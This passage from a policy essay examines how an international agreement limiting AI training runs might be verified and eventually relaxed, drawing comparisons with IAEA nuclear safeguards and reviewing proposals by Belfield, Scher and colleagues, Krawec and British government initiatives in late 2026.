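Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, explains why better inspection technology might not solve this. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

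Daley expects the disagreement to be self-reinforcing in AI. An inspector who measures how a data centre is used may also learn how fast a rival can mobilise its chips or how a laboratory organises its work. The inspected State therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better analysis tools can make this worse because they extract more secrets from the same data.

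Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing checks so that inspectors receive little beyond the evidence of compliance, and the inspected State can confirm what they collected. A short standard statement like the Agency's would suit this well, since it reveals almost nothing. But inspectors would have to see much more than the statement reveals in order to reach it, and Daley admits that nobody knows whether such filtering would work against a determined State.

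### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

In mid-2023 several companies, academics and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield answers three common criticisms of the idea:

- **Governments do not agree on the danger.** Critics say that the main powers shared a view of the nuclear threat when they founded the Agency in 1957, and have no such agreement about AI. Belfield replies that governments already treat advanced AI as a security problem, and that tests of new models will supply better evidence.
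- **AI is software.** Belfield accepts this for a finished model but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity.
- **The IAEA itself failed.** Belfield replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful.

The answer about software holds for large training runs but does not address copied models. The answer about the Agency's success is too general, because the Agency has been much better at accounting for declared material than at finding hidden plants. An AI agreement would depend heavily on finding what States had hidden.

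In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in State evaluation, without taking a side on whether to create a similar agency for AI. Krawec rates a shared database of public information about AI, built like the one the IAEA's analysts use, as highly feasible because independent researchers could set it up without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible, and itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre as low in feasibility because they need a central body with the power to demand them.

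Santana Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also argues for a multilateral body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA.

These writers borrow the Agency's inspections, accounting and intergovernmental role, but none seems to propose an AI version of the broader conclusion. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not include one either. Belfield describes the Agency as a monitor of "projects", meaning firms and facilities, and contrasts it with a rival proposal for a body that would certify whole jurisdictions. The broader conclusion, however, is a judgement about a whole State.

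### Easing inspections and penalties

The Agency can count spent fuel less often because a State without a hidden reprocessing plant would need time to build one. Inspectors would have less time to detect missing chips. A State that removed 1,000 of them from a declared data centre could start training as soon as it had a building with power and cooling, and could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Finding no hidden sites would therefore be a weaker reason to visit declared ones less often, unless the limit was so high that breaking it required many more chips.

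Scher and colleagues would reduce inspections for a different reason. They want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first, and fewer visits once tamper-resistant devices in the chips can show what the machines are doing. This makes sense because the devices would still be monitoring a State if it began to cheat after years of good behaviour.

Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement comes closest to easing penalties once a State is found compliant. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to States "determined to be compliant" with an international agency's standards. A State that failed to meet the standards could come into compliance and ask the members to reassess it. Belfield models this on the non-proliferation treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards.

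The proposal would offer China something that American export controls do not, since Belfield describes those as cutting off all access. It also gives governments a practical reason to let inspectors in. Belfield argues that a State could not simply collect its reward and then cheat, because chips go out of date so quickly that developers must keep buying new ones.

That argument is convincing if the worry is that a State will overtake the leading developers, but less so if the worry is that it will exceed a fixed limit on training, because old chips can still perform the necessary operations. Access to chips is also an odd reward for keeping to a limit on their use. Shipping 100,000 chips to a compliant State would give it the means to break the agreement faster, whereas ending an arms embargo on Iran would not have given it any uranium.

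Withholding chips also has drawbacks. Santana Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to smugglers and unregulated providers, where nobody can audit them. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of advanced NVIDIA chips. Smuggled chips make a later finding of no undeclared training harder to support, so there is a reasonable case for giving compliant States a lawful supply, as long as the chips stay in monitored data centres.

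Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a finding could also end a penalty. Parties could respond to forbidden AI work with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack, but they would have to stop once the coalition certified that the work had ceased. This finding would be much narrower than the IAEA's broader conclusion, because inspectors would need to confirm only that a known project was over.

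### Why compliance does not show that training is safe

Two good arguments support letting a compliant State resume restricted training. Governments may not keep to burdensome limits indefinitely if they gain nothing by it. A State that has opened its data centres to inspectors would also probably be easier to supervise, and easier to stop if a new training run went wrong.

But the danger comes from how a new model might behave, and a finding about what the State did last year would give no evidence of that. Even five years without a forbidden training run would show only that the government keeps its promises.

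Officials responsible for AI safety do not claim to know how such a model would behave. The AI Security Institute (2026), a British government body, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute said there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute saw "significant limitations" in today's safety methods.

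Governments would therefore need a separate finding about safety before anyone resumed restricted training. Belfield describes a suitable process, in which national regulators could require a developer to make a structured case that a planned training run is acceptably safe. The developer would set out the abilities and risks it expected, its protection against theft, and its plans for testing. If the regulators were not convinced, the run would not go ahead.

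A safety case concerns a particular training run, whereas a compliance finding concerns a State. A government with a perfect record might still propose a reckless run, and a poor record does not mean that a proposed run is dangerous, so an international body would need to consider both the safety case and the compliance finding.

As with nuclear safeguards, a safety test that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it would have revealed a danger if there were one. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that such tests cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of, so they prefer to limit computing power. Even for adjusting that limit, they want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. METR's warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure suggests the margin might have to grow.

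The compliance finding would still matter when governments decided whether to resume. If one country began a supervised run, the others would want to know that nobody was taking advantage of it to start an unsupervised one.

Such a finding could also be a reason to keep the limits. Scher and colleagues write that leaders may one day weigh the risk that someone is secretly building a superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves. Leaders with good evidence that their rivals were complying would have less to fear from waiting.

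### Proposed terms for ending the limits

Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration and want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open but suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions might include:

- a strong research field in alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a record of success over several years;
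- an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a single AI project, monitored by the whole world, that proceeds with caution.

Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. The list does not include proof that each State has obeyed the limits, though the controls and the monitored project could hardly work without such proof.

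They expect this to take a long time, possibly decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also doubt that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, because systems good enough to help might already be unsafe.

The draft includes some ways to relax the rules before then. The technical body could approve exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Under supervision, some of these could include work that is otherwise banned. The body could also test models trained within the limits and use the results to propose new limits. Every three years the parties would review how the agreement was working. The United States and China could each veto an exception or a higher limit.

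These exceptions are the closest the draft comes to permitting restricted training. They depend on the proposed activity, so a State could not earn one through good behavior alone. This seems the right test, but "deemed safe" is a vague standard, and the technical body's director, who would apply it, would depend on the two leading AI powers for the job.

A State could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its most advanced chipmaking equipment. The other parties would seek to certify that it could no longer develop dangerous AI. To do that reliably, they would need to know that it had no hidden chips, which would require evidence much like that for a broader conclusion. But the finding would not ease any limits, and the State would face attack if it later tried to build a superintelligence.

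Belfield's proposed agency would not stop advanced training, so it would not need such a finding to let training resume. It would promote AI as well as check it, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy, and developers could train larger models if they met the safety and security standards. Al Ramiah and colleagues do propose a halt, but they call it temporary.

### What governments were proposing in late 2026

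Governments had not got as far as agreeing on limits. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
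- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The announcement sets no cap on training and does not mention a compliance finding or terms for relaxing any rules.

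Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

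Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage route to their treaty. It begins with a joint declaration by the two countries' leaders, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Limits on training come only in the third stage. The talks so far fall mostly within the first two stages, and neither government has publicly committed to notifying the other of its training runs.

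The British proposal for independent checks on how developers manage risk would do little to reveal a secret data centre. But it could give governments some practice in judging whether a training run is safe, and they would need that practice before they could responsibly lift a limit.
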